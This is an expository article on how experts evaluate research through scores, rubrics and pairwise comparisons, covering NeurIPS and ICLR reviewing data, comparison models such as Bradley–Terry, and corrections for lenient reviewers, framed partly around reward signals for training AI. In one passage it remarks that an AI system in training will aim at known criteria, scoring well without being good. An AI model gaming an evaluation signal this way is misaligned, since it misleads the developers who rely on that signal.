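# Scores, rubrics and pairwise comparisons in the expert evaluation of research

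## What experts are asked for, and why their answers differ

Peer review is the judgment of research by people who work in the same field. Journals and conferences rely on it to choose what to publish, and funders to choose what to pay for. Developers who train AI systems to produce research now need such judgments too, as a reward signal, which is the number or preference a system is trained to obtain. Whoever runs the process must decide what to ask the experts, and the choice matters because experts who read the same work often answer differently.

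Machine learning conferences supply much of the data on this. They handle thousands of submissions a year, some publish their reviews, and their organisers have experimented on their own procedures.

### Three formats

An absolute score is a number that an expert gives one piece of work on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another specific work. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the expert judges separately, sometimes with a rule for combining the judgments. In a pairwise comparison, the expert says which of two works is better. A ranking extends this to three or more works and may be partial or contain ties.

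Take three papers, three reviewers and a scale from 1 to 10, and let each reviewer read two of the papers.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 4 | – |
| Reviewer B | – | 9 | 8 |
| Reviewer C | 6 | – | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Paper 3 has the highest average score. But B, the only reviewer who read both paper 2 and paper 3, preferred paper 2. Paper 2's average is lower because A gave it a 4, and A may simply be a harsh marker, since A also gave paper 1 a 2 where C gave it a 6. If the organisers had asked only for comparisons, the reviewers would presumably have reported 2 over 1, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, which give the ranking 2, 3, 1. That ranking would be the same whether all three papers deserved a prize or none deserved publication, so an organiser with a fixed standard cannot tell from it which papers meet that standard.

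NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (formerly NIPS), has tried all three formats. In 2014 its reviewers gave each paper one main score from 1 to 10. The instructions, reprinted in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), asked for absolute judgments and told reviewers not to balance their high scores against their low ones. Even so, the scale included comparisons, since a 10 meant the top 5% of accepted papers and an 8 the top 50%. In 2016 the organisers replaced the single score with a rubric of technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, each scored from 1 to 5. They left it to the area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, to combine these scores. Once the reviews were in, the organisers also asked every reviewer to rank the papers they had reviewed. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016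 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that 2,189 did.

### Why A wrote 4 and B wrote 9

The simplest explanation for the gap on paper 2 is random noise. Perhaps A read it late at night, missed the main result, and would have given it a 7 on another day. Chance also affects which issues a reviewer notices. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the written reviews from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate points. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a larger pool of reviewers would eventually raise. Only 34% of reviewers' points also appeared in the reviews of a second committee that read the same paper. A language model that checked the concrete criticisms judged that the paper itself refuted 18% of them, though it read final versions, which authors may have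 corrected after review. Averaging over more reviewers reduces random error, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers.

Leniency behaves differently. It is a reviewer's tendency to score everything higher than other reviewers would, or lower if the reviewer is harsh. If A sits five points below B on every paper, a second reading by A changes nothing, but an organiser who knows the offset can subtract it. (The six scores above happen to fit pure leniency exactly, and the correction puts paper 2 first.)

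Reviewers also stretch or compress parts of the scale, and subtracting a constant from each reviewer's scores can't correct for that. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a moderate reviewer and an extreme one who both score from 0 to 1. The moderate reviewer's 0.2 corresponds to the extreme reviewer's 0.1, but the moderate reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to a 0.9. Their model covers any such difference in how reviewers turn the same judgment into a number, which is called miscalibration. Reviewer $j$ gives a paper of value $x$ the score $f_j(x)$, where $f_j$ is an unknown, strictly increasing function. Leniency is the simplest case, $f_j(x) = x + b_j$. Because $f_j$ is strictly increasing, each reviewer still gives the better of two papers the higher score.

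Finally, A and B may agree on a paper's strengths and weaknesses but differ on how much each one matters. Suppose both fill in a rubric for paper 2, giving it 3 for soundness and 10 for novelty. If A puts six sevenths of the weight on soundness and B puts six sevenths on novelty, A's overall score is 4 and B's is 9. Researchers call this commensuration bias. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes an attempt to eliminate it at AAAI 2013, a general artificial intelligence conference. Reviewers there scored eight criteria from 1 to 6. The chairs, who wanted "exciting but imperfect papers", gave them an exact rule for turning the eight scores into a recommendation, but many reviewers ignored it.

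The newest figures on weights come from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, where reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution before they give an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used 75,859 reviews from 2026 to estimate the function that best maps the three criteria scores to the overall rating for the community as a whole. Contribution accounts for 47% of what the criteria can predict about the rating. An extra point on one criterion adds about 0.4 to the rating when the other criteria are scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are scored 3 or 4, so the function is not a weighted sum. The median review's rating differs from the function's output by 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When Kitch and Shah replaced every rating with the function's output, 16% of decisions changed in a simplified model that accepts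 the papers with the highest average ratings.

That 16% probably overstates the effect of differing weights. ICLR ratings move in steps of 2 while the function's output is continuous, so a reviewer who follows the community's weights perfectly and rounds to the nearest step can still differ from the function's output by up to a point. A lenient overall rating on top of ordinary criteria scores would also count as a difference in weights. A reviewer may also rate a paper differently for a good reason that the three criteria do not cover, as Kitch and Shah acknowledge.

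Comparisons can therefore remove only some of the disagreement between reviewers. Leniency and an odd use of the scale do not change the order in which a reviewer ranks papers, so a comparison removes the effects of both. But a reviewer who misread paper 2 will also misplace it in a comparison, and A and B, who weight soundness and novelty in opposite ways, will still disagree when a sound paper is compared with a novel one. The benefit of comparisons depends on how much of the disagreement comes from the scale.

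### A quality that nobody observes

To speak of error at all is to presume a right answer. Statistical work on reviewing calls it latent quality, the unobserved quantity that scores and comparisons supposedly measure. Few researchers in this area claim that a paper has one true quality in any deep sense. Liu and colleagues settle for a definition in terms of reviewers: the latent quality of paper $i$ is

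$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_i}[Y_{ir}],$$

the average of the scores $Y_{ir}$ that reviewers $r$ would give it if everyone in the eligible population $P_i$ read it unaided. A committee's average is then a small sample from that population, and its error has a definite size.

However, nobody can observe $\mu_i$ directly. Liu and colleagues estimate that a stable value could take dozens of independent reviewers per paper, and conferences typically find between three and six, so researchers use proxies. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, a study at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set aside one score for each paper and treated the average of its other scores as a proxy for the "expected review score". This is a fair way to measure noise, but it cannot expose a mistake that reviewers share, because the proxy contains the same mistake. The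 definition also depends on how reviewers use the scale. A reviewer who ranges from 1 to 10 moves an average further than one who stays between 5 and 7, even if the two hold equally strong opinions.

Citations are the obvious candidate for an outside measure. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers of NeurIPS 2014 seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no detectable correlation with the logarithm of citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The result rules out citations as a simple answer key, but it does not show that reviewers misjudged quality, because citations measure influence,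 which is only one of the things the 2014 form asked about.

### Two committees, the same papers

Without an answer key, researchers can at least check experts against each other. The organisers of NeurIPS 2014 sent about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two committees that worked independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the remaining 43, which is 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have split on about 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That fraction is rough because each committee accepted only some forty papers. Cortes and Lawrence give 38% to 64% as the plausible range for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept.

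The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) conclude that the process was about as random as it had been seven years earlier. The committees agreed even less about the top papers. One picked 29 for oral and spotlight presentations, the other picked 25, and they had 3 in common.

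Which of the causes is at work here? For 2014 there is a partial answer, because Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from that year:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score for paper $i$ that all its reviewers share, $b_j$ is the leniency of reviewer $j$, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency made up about 9% of the variation in scores, while private opinion made up about 45%, nearly as much as the papers themselves. This gives little reason to hope that better use of the scale will fix reviewing. The 9% is a lower limit for scale effects, though, because the model treats leniency as a constant offset. Any stretching or squeezing of the scale is counted as private opinion, together with noise and differing weights.

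The model may overstate even the papers' share of the variance in scores. Cortes and Lawrence note that 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, is close to the correlation of 0.55 that they observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is the correlation the model implies between two single reviewers after the correction for leniency. Averaging over three reviewers cuts the private part to a third, from 1.27 to 0.42, so the implied correlation rises to 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75, well above the observed value. One possible explanation is discussion within each committee, where reviewers read each other's reviews and their scores converge. The resulting agreement is then counted in the papers' share, although a second committee would not reproduce it.

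Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points to the same bias in a related model of ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025. The model attributes 38% to 58% of the variance to the paper under review, depending on the year, and estimates disagreement between two hypothetical committees at 20% to 25%. These numbers are tentative and come from a preprint by one independent researcher. When tested against the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, with four reviewers per committee, the method gave 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% in the experiment. Huang considers the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of how much a decision depends on which reviewers are assigned.

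### What makes a signal usable

A format earns its place by the signal it yields, and a usable signal has to meet four demands that pull against each other.

Scores must distinguish better works from worse ones. When scores bunch in a narrow part of the scale, which is called score compression, papers of different quality get the same number. A ceiling effect is compression at the top, where good and excellent work can no longer be told apart. Random variation also makes works harder to tell apart, even when reviewers use the whole scale. The usual measure of how well scores distinguish works is inter-rater reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the works rather than between the raters. Based on the 2014 figures, a single raw NeurIPS score has a reliability of about 46%.

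A score should also mean the same thing regardless of who gives it and when. ICLR changed its scale three times between 2019 and 2022. Its reviewers had ten levels in 2019, four in 2020 (1, 3, 6 and 8), ten again in 2021 and six from 2022, so a 6 has been the sixth level of ten, the third of four and the fourth of six. Pairwise comparisons have no labels whose meaning could change, but the quality of the competing papers can, and a win over weak papers in a poor year counts the same as a win over strong ones.

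Expert time is scarce, so the time an evaluation method takes also matters. Huang finds that four reviews per paper were usual for NeurIPS 2021. At that rate, reviewing 882 papers a second time takes about 3,500 extra reviews. A single comparison may take little time, but the 1,678 submissions of 2014 form 1.4 million pairs. A reviewer who has already read four papers can rank them in a few minutes, which gives the results of six comparisons.

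The hardest requirement for a signal is that work should not be able to do well on it without being good. Agreement between raters does not guarantee this. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by the number of references; their decisions would match perfectly and be worthless. Larger committees do not help either, because averaging does not remove an error that every reviewer shares. Liu and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they gave reviewers simulated by a language model a common checklist for NeurIPS papers. Small committees came closer to the population average with the checklist than without it. At about ten reviewers the advantage was gone, because by then the bias the checklist added to everyone's scores was as large as the noise it removed.

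Authors who know the criteria can aim at them, and an AI system in training will do so automatically. Scoring well on one criterion may be enough. Under AAAI's 2013 rule, a paper qualified for "strong accept" with a 5 or 6 on any one criterion and no 1 on the others, so a clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect could have qualified.

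## Mathematical results on when comparisons beat scores

A pairwise comparison records which of two papers a reviewer thinks is better, but not by how much. To work out the effect of losing that information, statisticians need a model of how often a reviewer prefers the worse paper.

### From quality to win probability

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a model meant for judgments of excellence as well as of physical intensity. In its simplest version, known as Case V, paper $i$ has a quality $w_i$. A reviewer perceives the difference between two papers' qualities plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prefers paper $i$ if the result is positive. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is therefore

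$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i - w_j}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i - w_j)/\sigma}}.$$

In the running example, once leniency is removed, the six scores fit qualities of −1 for paper 1, 0 for paper 3 and 1 for paper 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the Bradley–Terry model gives paper 2 a 73% chance of beating paper 3 and an 88% chance of beating paper 1. Thurstone's model gives 84% and 98%. Most of the difference arises because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in Thurstone's formula but not in the Bradley–Terry formula. With equal standard deviations, the Bradley–Terry figures become 86% and 97%.

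The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets. A reviewer picks paper $i$ as the best of a set $S$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ is best in } S) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{w_k}},$$

then sets it aside and picks the best of the rest in the same way, until the ranking is complete. In the example, paper 2 comes first with probability 0.67, and paper 3 then beats paper 1 with probability 0.73. The correct ranking, 2, 3, 1, thus has a probability of 0.49. It is the most likely ranking, yet a single reviewer produces it slightly less than half the time.

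### The missing zero point

These formulas depend only on differences in quality, so if every paper's quality rises by 5, every win probability stays the same. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine a zero point, even with unlimited data. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, set one by convention by requiring the qualities to sum to zero. The unit is also arbitrary, because the formulas use only the ratio of each difference to the noise.

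An organiser who wants to know which papers clear an absolute bar has to set the scale's zero point using information from outside the comparisons, for instance by adding a paper whose position relative to the bar is already known. Developers who train an AI system on comparisons alone have the same problem.

### What the comparison graph has to look like

In the running example, the comparisons within each reviewer's scores together give the order 2, 3, 1, but not the gaps in quality. Paper 2 never loses, so the Bradley–Terry model keeps fitting the data better as paper 2's estimated quality goes to infinity. Estimating a gap requires repeated comparisons in which the weaker paper sometimes wins. For this reason, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues assume a known limit $B$ on how far any quality lies from zero and show that the worst-case error is unbounded without this limit.

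The comparisons must also link all the papers. They form a graph in which each paper is a point and a line joins any two papers that a reviewer has compared. If this graph splits into two separate pieces, adding a constant to every quality in one piece does not change the probability of any outcome in the comparisons made, so the data cannot show how the two groups stand relative to each other. A graph is called connected if a path joins every two points, and for the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models a connected graph is enough to recover all the qualities from unlimited data.

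A connected graph is enough only because these models turn win rates into distances. Suppose that C had not reviewed. Papers 1 and 3 would still be linked through paper 2, but knowing that paper 2 is better than both does not put them in order. Repeated comparisons would help under the Bradley–Terry model. If paper 2 beat paper 1 in 88% of comparisons and paper 3 in 73%, the model would place paper 3 above paper 1. Under the noisy sorting model, however, the better paper wins with the same probability however large the gap. Paper 2 would then have equal win rates against both, and no number of comparisons with paper 2 could separate them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves more generally that, under noisy sorting, some connected graphs leave an error that never vanishes, including graphs with a large set of items that nobody compared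 with one another.

### How many comparisons are enough

If reviewers make $n$ comparisons of $d$ papers, spread evenly over all pairs, the average squared error per paper is proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$. The error therefore depends on the number of comparisons per paper, so a conference that doubles in size needs twice as many comparisons to keep the same error, although it has four times as many pairs.

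Reviewers do not have to compare every pair of papers. Shah and colleagues show that the error shrinks at the same rate when the compared pairs form a sparse but well-connected graph, called an expander. For the 1,678 submissions to NeurIPS 2014, comparing each paper with ten others would take 8,390 pairs instead of 1.4 million. Asking reviewers to pick the best of three or four papers instead of the better of two changes the error only by a constant factor.

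The shape of the graph matters much more. In a chain, where reviewers compare each paper only with its two neighbours, errors accumulate, and the average squared error grows at least as fast as $d^2/n$. The same happens when reviewers compare papers thoroughly within each half of the set but compare only one pair across the halves. Shah and colleagues conjecture a formula for the error on any graph, based on its Laplacian matrix, which records how often each pair was compared. Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Under the conjectured formula, a chain of 100 papers needs about 34 times as many comparisons as an even spread over all pairs to reach the same accuracy. Shah and colleagues also tested five graph shapes with crowd workers, who estimated areas, ages and distances. The workers' errors broadly followed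 the theory, with the complete graph best and the chain worst.

A conference can easily end up with something like the two halves, because few reviewers read both learning theory and robotics. The order within each field may be well supported, but the ranking of one field's papers against the other's depends on those few reviewers.

### One noisy score against one noisy comparison

There is a simple argument that scores should always be at least as good as comparisons. Anyone who has scores can turn them into comparisons, but not the reverse, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, converting data cannot add information.

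Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, reject the premise. The argument assumes that a person who compares two items first scores each one and then subtracts. If people compare in some other way, a direct comparison may be more accurate than one derived from their scores. The paper therefore gives each format its own noise:

$$\text{score: } y = w_i + \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

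$$\text{comparison: } y = \operatorname{sign}(w_i - w_j + \epsilon), \quad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_o^2)$$

For each format, Shah, Parekh and colleagues then study the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimator under the least favourable qualities. With $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is exactly $\sigma_c^2 d/n$ for scores. For comparisons it lies between

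$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right].$$

Both formats share the factor $d/n$, so it cancels. Comparisons are better if $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scores are better if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Given enough judgments, which format is better depends on the noise and the spread of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgments.

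These conditions leave almost any real case undecided. With $B = 1$ and $\sigma_o = 1$, the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only if the noise in scores exceeds about 100, and a win for scores only if it is below about 0.004.

A rough calculation gives a more useful threshold. When the gaps are small relative to the noise, which is the best case for comparisons, the sign of a noisy difference carries $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information in the difference itself. For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, this puts the break-even point at $\sigma_o^2 \approx 1.27\,\sigma_c^2$. A reviewer who compares two papers by privately scoring both has $\sigma_o^2 = 2\sigma_c^2$, so scores win. Leniency narrows the gap because it adds noise to scores but cancels within a reviewer's comparison. With the NeurIPS 2014 variances (0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for private opinion), $\sigma_c^2$ is 1.51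 and $\sigma_o^2$ is 2.54. The ratio is 1.7, still on the side of scores. On these numbers, removing leniency is not enough to make one comparison worth one score. Reviewers would also have to judge more accurately when they compare. (Four papers do yield six comparisons and only four scores, but the six overlap heavily.)

### Do people judge better when they compare?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned each worker to a scoring or a comparison version. To measure both versions the same way, they converted the scores into comparisons and counted wrong answers, with a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating search results and rating product taglines, have no right answer, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

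The 2015 paper has the same seven tasks but different figures for several of them.

| Task | Error when comparing (2014 / 2015) | Error when scoring (2014 / 2015) | Median time, comparing / scoring (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 6% | 18% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 13% | 17% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 17% | 46% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
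| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 40% | 46% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 20% | 31% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 31% | 27% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% / 44% | 31% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

Comparisons beat scores on all seven tasks in the 2014 figures and on six in the 2015 figures, where most of the margins are smaller. The exception in 2015 is the task in which workers judged taglines on originality, clarity and relevance. The two formats are about equal on this task, which is the most like reviewing a paper. Comparisons have the clearest advantage for circles and piano notes, where people can perceive which of two items is larger or higher without being able to put a number on either.

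Workers who compared items saw the same items in pairs, so they apparently gave about half as many answers, which could explain much of the time they saved.

Comparisons with fewer errors per answer can still give worse final estimates than scores, because each comparison carries little information. To test the final estimates on three tasks, Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each version, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a lower average squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores gave a slightly lower one for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). This fits the theory, since the two formats' raw errors in 2015 were most similar for spelling. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures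 agreement between two rankings. Their tau was 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling, 0.547 against 0.085 for distances, and 0.513 against 0.304 for notes.

The distance result looks doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs come out in the wrong order. That matches the 2014 error rate for scores but is hard to reconcile with the corrected rate of 20%. The 2015 paper nevertheless repeats the tau unchanged. The test also rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, so it ignored the zero point, which only scores can supply.

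Shah and colleagues recommend that anyone choosing a format first measure how noisy each one is on a few items with known answers, but there are no such items for research papers.

### Scores still help when nobody trusts the scale

Wang and Shah model miscalibration by assuming only that reviewer $j$'s scoring function $f_j$ is strictly increasing. They prove that even then, scores contain usable information beyond the order in which each reviewer's scores rank the items, contrary to what researchers widely believed.

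The basic case has two papers and two reviewers. Each reviewer reads a different paper, assigned by a fair coin flip. Neither reviewer can rank the papers without having read both, so a method restricted to rankings can only guess and is right half the time.

Choosing the paper with the higher score is sometimes no better than guessing. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and one reviewer reports $x$ while the other reports $x + 1$. The lenient reviewer's paper always wins, but it is the better paper exactly half the time. No other fixed rule beats guessing in every case either. If a rule sometimes picks the lower-scored paper, that choice is wrong for some pair of reviewers with identical scales.

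Wang and Shah's solution is to randomize. Their estimator picks the paper with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two scores and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(t) = t/(1+t)$. The larger the gap between the scores, the more often the estimator follows them.

To see why this works, let $x$ be the value of the better paper and $x'$ that of the worse one. Depending on the coin, the better paper leads by $f_1(x) - f_2(x')$ or by $f_2(x) - f_1(x')$, where a negative lead is a deficit. The two leads add up to

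$$[f_1(x) - f_1(x')] + [f_2(x) - f_2(x')],$$

which is positive because both functions are increasing. So if the better paper falls behind under one assignment, it is ahead by more under the other. The estimator trusts large gaps more than small ones, so it gains more from the favourable assignment than it loses from the unfavourable one.

For example, B gave papers 2 and 3 scores of 9 and 8, and A, who marks five points lower, would give them 4 and 3. If B reads paper 2 and A reads paper 3, paper 2 gets 9 and paper 3 gets 3, and the estimator correctly picks paper 2 with probability 0.93. If they swap, paper 2 gets 4 and paper 3 gets 8, and the estimator picks paper 2 with probability 0.10. On average it is right 51.4% of the time.

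An advantage of 1.4 percentage points is small, and the advantage can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the reviewers' scales were 100 points apart instead of five, the success rate would be 50.005%. In Wang and Shah's simulation with values between 0 and 1, the estimator cut the error rate by about 9% when one reviewer added a point to every score, so it was right between 54% and 55% of the time. When both reviewers reported true values, it cut the error rate by about 25%, for a success rate of about 62%. But choosing the higher score is always right in that case, so protecting against the worst scales greatly reduces accuracy when the scales are good.

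The idea extends to longer lists. In Wang and Shah's ranking result, each reviewer scores two papers, and pairs are assigned to reviewers at random. The method starts from an order that agrees with how each reviewer ranked their two papers, then uses scores from different reviewers to order neighbouring papers that those rankings leave undecided. If all true orders are equally likely, this method is more likely to find the complete order than any method that uses only rankings. For example, without reviewer C, the rankings would not determine the order of papers 1 and 3. A gave paper 1 a 2 and B gave paper 3 an 8, so the method would put paper 3 ahead of paper 1 with probability 0.93.

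This result shows that discarding the numbers loses information even under the worst assumptions about the scale. It gives an organiser little reason to prefer scores in practice, because the guaranteed gain can be arbitrarily small.

### Where research breaks the assumptions

Each reviewer reads few papers. If every reviewer had read four, the roughly 6,000 scores that Cortes and Lawrence analysed for NeurIPS 2014 would contain about 9,000 comparisons, less than 1% of all possible pairs. That is far short of the even spread over pairs in the 2014 theorem. The models also require independent comparisons, but comparisons from the same reviewer are not independent. A reviewer who misreads one of four papers may get three of the six comparisons wrong.

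Conferences also match reviewers to papers by expertise, whereas Wang and Shah's guarantee depends on assigning them by coin flip. If A always read paper 2 and B always read paper 3, their estimator would choose the worse paper nine times out of ten. Their basic model also assumes that all reviewers see the same value in a paper and differ only in how they report it, but private opinion accounted for about 45% of the variation in NeurIPS scores. They prove an extension to noisy scores, but leave open how to handle miscalibration together with noise and differences of taste in real peer review.

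Some papers divide reviewers more than others, but Case V and Bradley–Terry assume that all papers divide them equally. Thurstone's example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has three specimens, A, B and C, each with a wider spread of perceived excellence than the one before. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B in 71%, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. A model that assumes equal spreads would make the two gaps the same. In peer review, such a model would understate the lead of an ambitious paper that some reviewers love and others dismiss.

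Finally, merit has several dimensions, so preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three reviewers judge papers X, Y and Z, and each cares about only one criterion.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three reviewers prefer Y to X, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y. No assignment of a single quality value to each paper can reproduce these majorities. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three papers the same quality and predicts an even chance in every pair, although each majority is two to one. Averaging the scores does not separate the papers either, because each averages 2. More reviewers with the same three priorities would only provide more evidence of the same cycle.

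## Statistical corrections for lenient and harsh reviewers

Rankings remove leniency by discarding the scores. An organiser can instead keep the scores, estimate each reviewer's leniency and subtract it. Most methods start from the additive model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the NeurIPS 2014 scores, $y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$, in which a score is the sum of the paper's quality $f_i$, the reviewer's leniency $b_j$ and the reviewer's private opinion $\epsilon_{ij}$.

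### Solving the running example

Reviewer B scored paper 2 five points higher than reviewer A did, reviewer C scored paper 1 four points higher than A did, and B scored paper 3 one point higher than C did. These gaps are consistent, because five is four plus one, so the model can fit all six scores without any noise. If A's leniency is $b_A$, then B's is $b_A + 5$ and C's is $b_A + 4$. Requiring the leniencies to sum to zero gives $3b_A + 9 = 0$, so $b_A = -3$. Subtracting each reviewer's leniency from their scores gives the papers' qualities.

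| | Leniency | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | −3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | – |
| Reviewer B | +2 | – | 9 − 2 = 7 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Reviewer C | +1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | – | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Quality | | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Paper 2 moves from second place to first, ahead of paper 3.

As with comparisons, the zero point is a convention. Adding 2 to every reviewer's leniency and subtracting 2 from every quality fits the scores equally well, so the correction cannot detect that a whole committee is too generous.

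Even with this convention, the answer is unique only if shared papers link the reviewers. Suppose C had not reviewed and B had read only paper 3, so that A and B had no paper in common. B's score of 8 would then fit both a paper worth 8 read by a neutral reviewer and a paper worth 3 read by a reviewer who is five points too generous. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, show that the solution is unique exactly when the graph that joins each reviewer to the papers they read is connected, much as the Bradley–Terry model needs a connected graph of comparisons.

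A common shortcut is to shift each reviewer's scores so that all reviewers have the same average. In the example, B's average is 8.5, which is 2.5 points above the overall average of 6, but B's leniency is only 2. The other half point is there because B read the two best papers. The shifted scores still rank the papers correctly, but the gaps between papers shrink from 1 point to 0.75. The error can be much larger when some reviewers get much better papers than others. Kenna (2020), in *Two cultures*, describes a grant panel at Coventry University where one assessor's average mark was about half another's, and points out that the lower-scoring assessor may have been given worse bids.

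### Giving confident scores more weight

MacKay and colleagues ask each assessor to report an uncertainty $\sigma_{ij}$ with every score, large enough that the assessor would put a two-thirds chance on the right score lying within $\sigma_{ij}$ of the one given. Their method then chooses the qualities and leniencies that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,(y_{ij} - f_i - b_j)^2, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{ij}^2}.$$

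At the minimum,

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}(y_{ij} - b_j)}{\sum_j c_{ij}}, \qquad b_j = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}(y_{ij} - f_i)}{\sum_i c_{ij}}.$$

A paper's quality is the weighted average of its scores after correcting each for the reviewer's leniency, and a reviewer's leniency is the weighted average of how far their scores exceed the quality of the papers they scored. With equal weights, this is a method the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1940 for crop trials.

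Weights make no difference in the running example because the model fits it exactly. Suppose instead that C had given paper 3 a 4 rather than a 7. The gaps between reviewers would then be inconsistent by three points. With equal weights, the method spreads this mismatch over the six scores, half a point each, and paper 3 comes last, one point behind paper 1. If the reported uncertainty were three times as large for C's 4 as for each of the other scores, the method would assign 1.9 points of the mismatch to the 4 and only 0.2 to each other score. Paper 3 would then stay narrowly ahead of paper 1.

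MacKay and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 items and 15 assessors, roughly the size of the applied mathematics panel in the UK's 2008 research assessment. Qualities and leniencies both had a standard deviation of 15 on a scale from 0 to 100. With two assessors per item, the plain average missed the true value by about 10 points, and reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. With Fisher's method, two or three were enough, and the confidence weights reduced the error by about another point.

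These conditions favour correction far more than those at a conference. Each simulated assessor scored at least 400 items, and when the three confidence levels were equally common, the variance of leniency was about twice that of the noise, compared with about a fifth at NeurIPS 2014.

The second test used lightly altered data from a university's internal grant competition. Eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the panel funded the ten with the highest averages. Fisher's method would have replaced four of those ten, and the confidence-weighted method would have replaced five. Under the confidence-weighted method, the assessors' estimated leniency ranged from −25 to +18 points.

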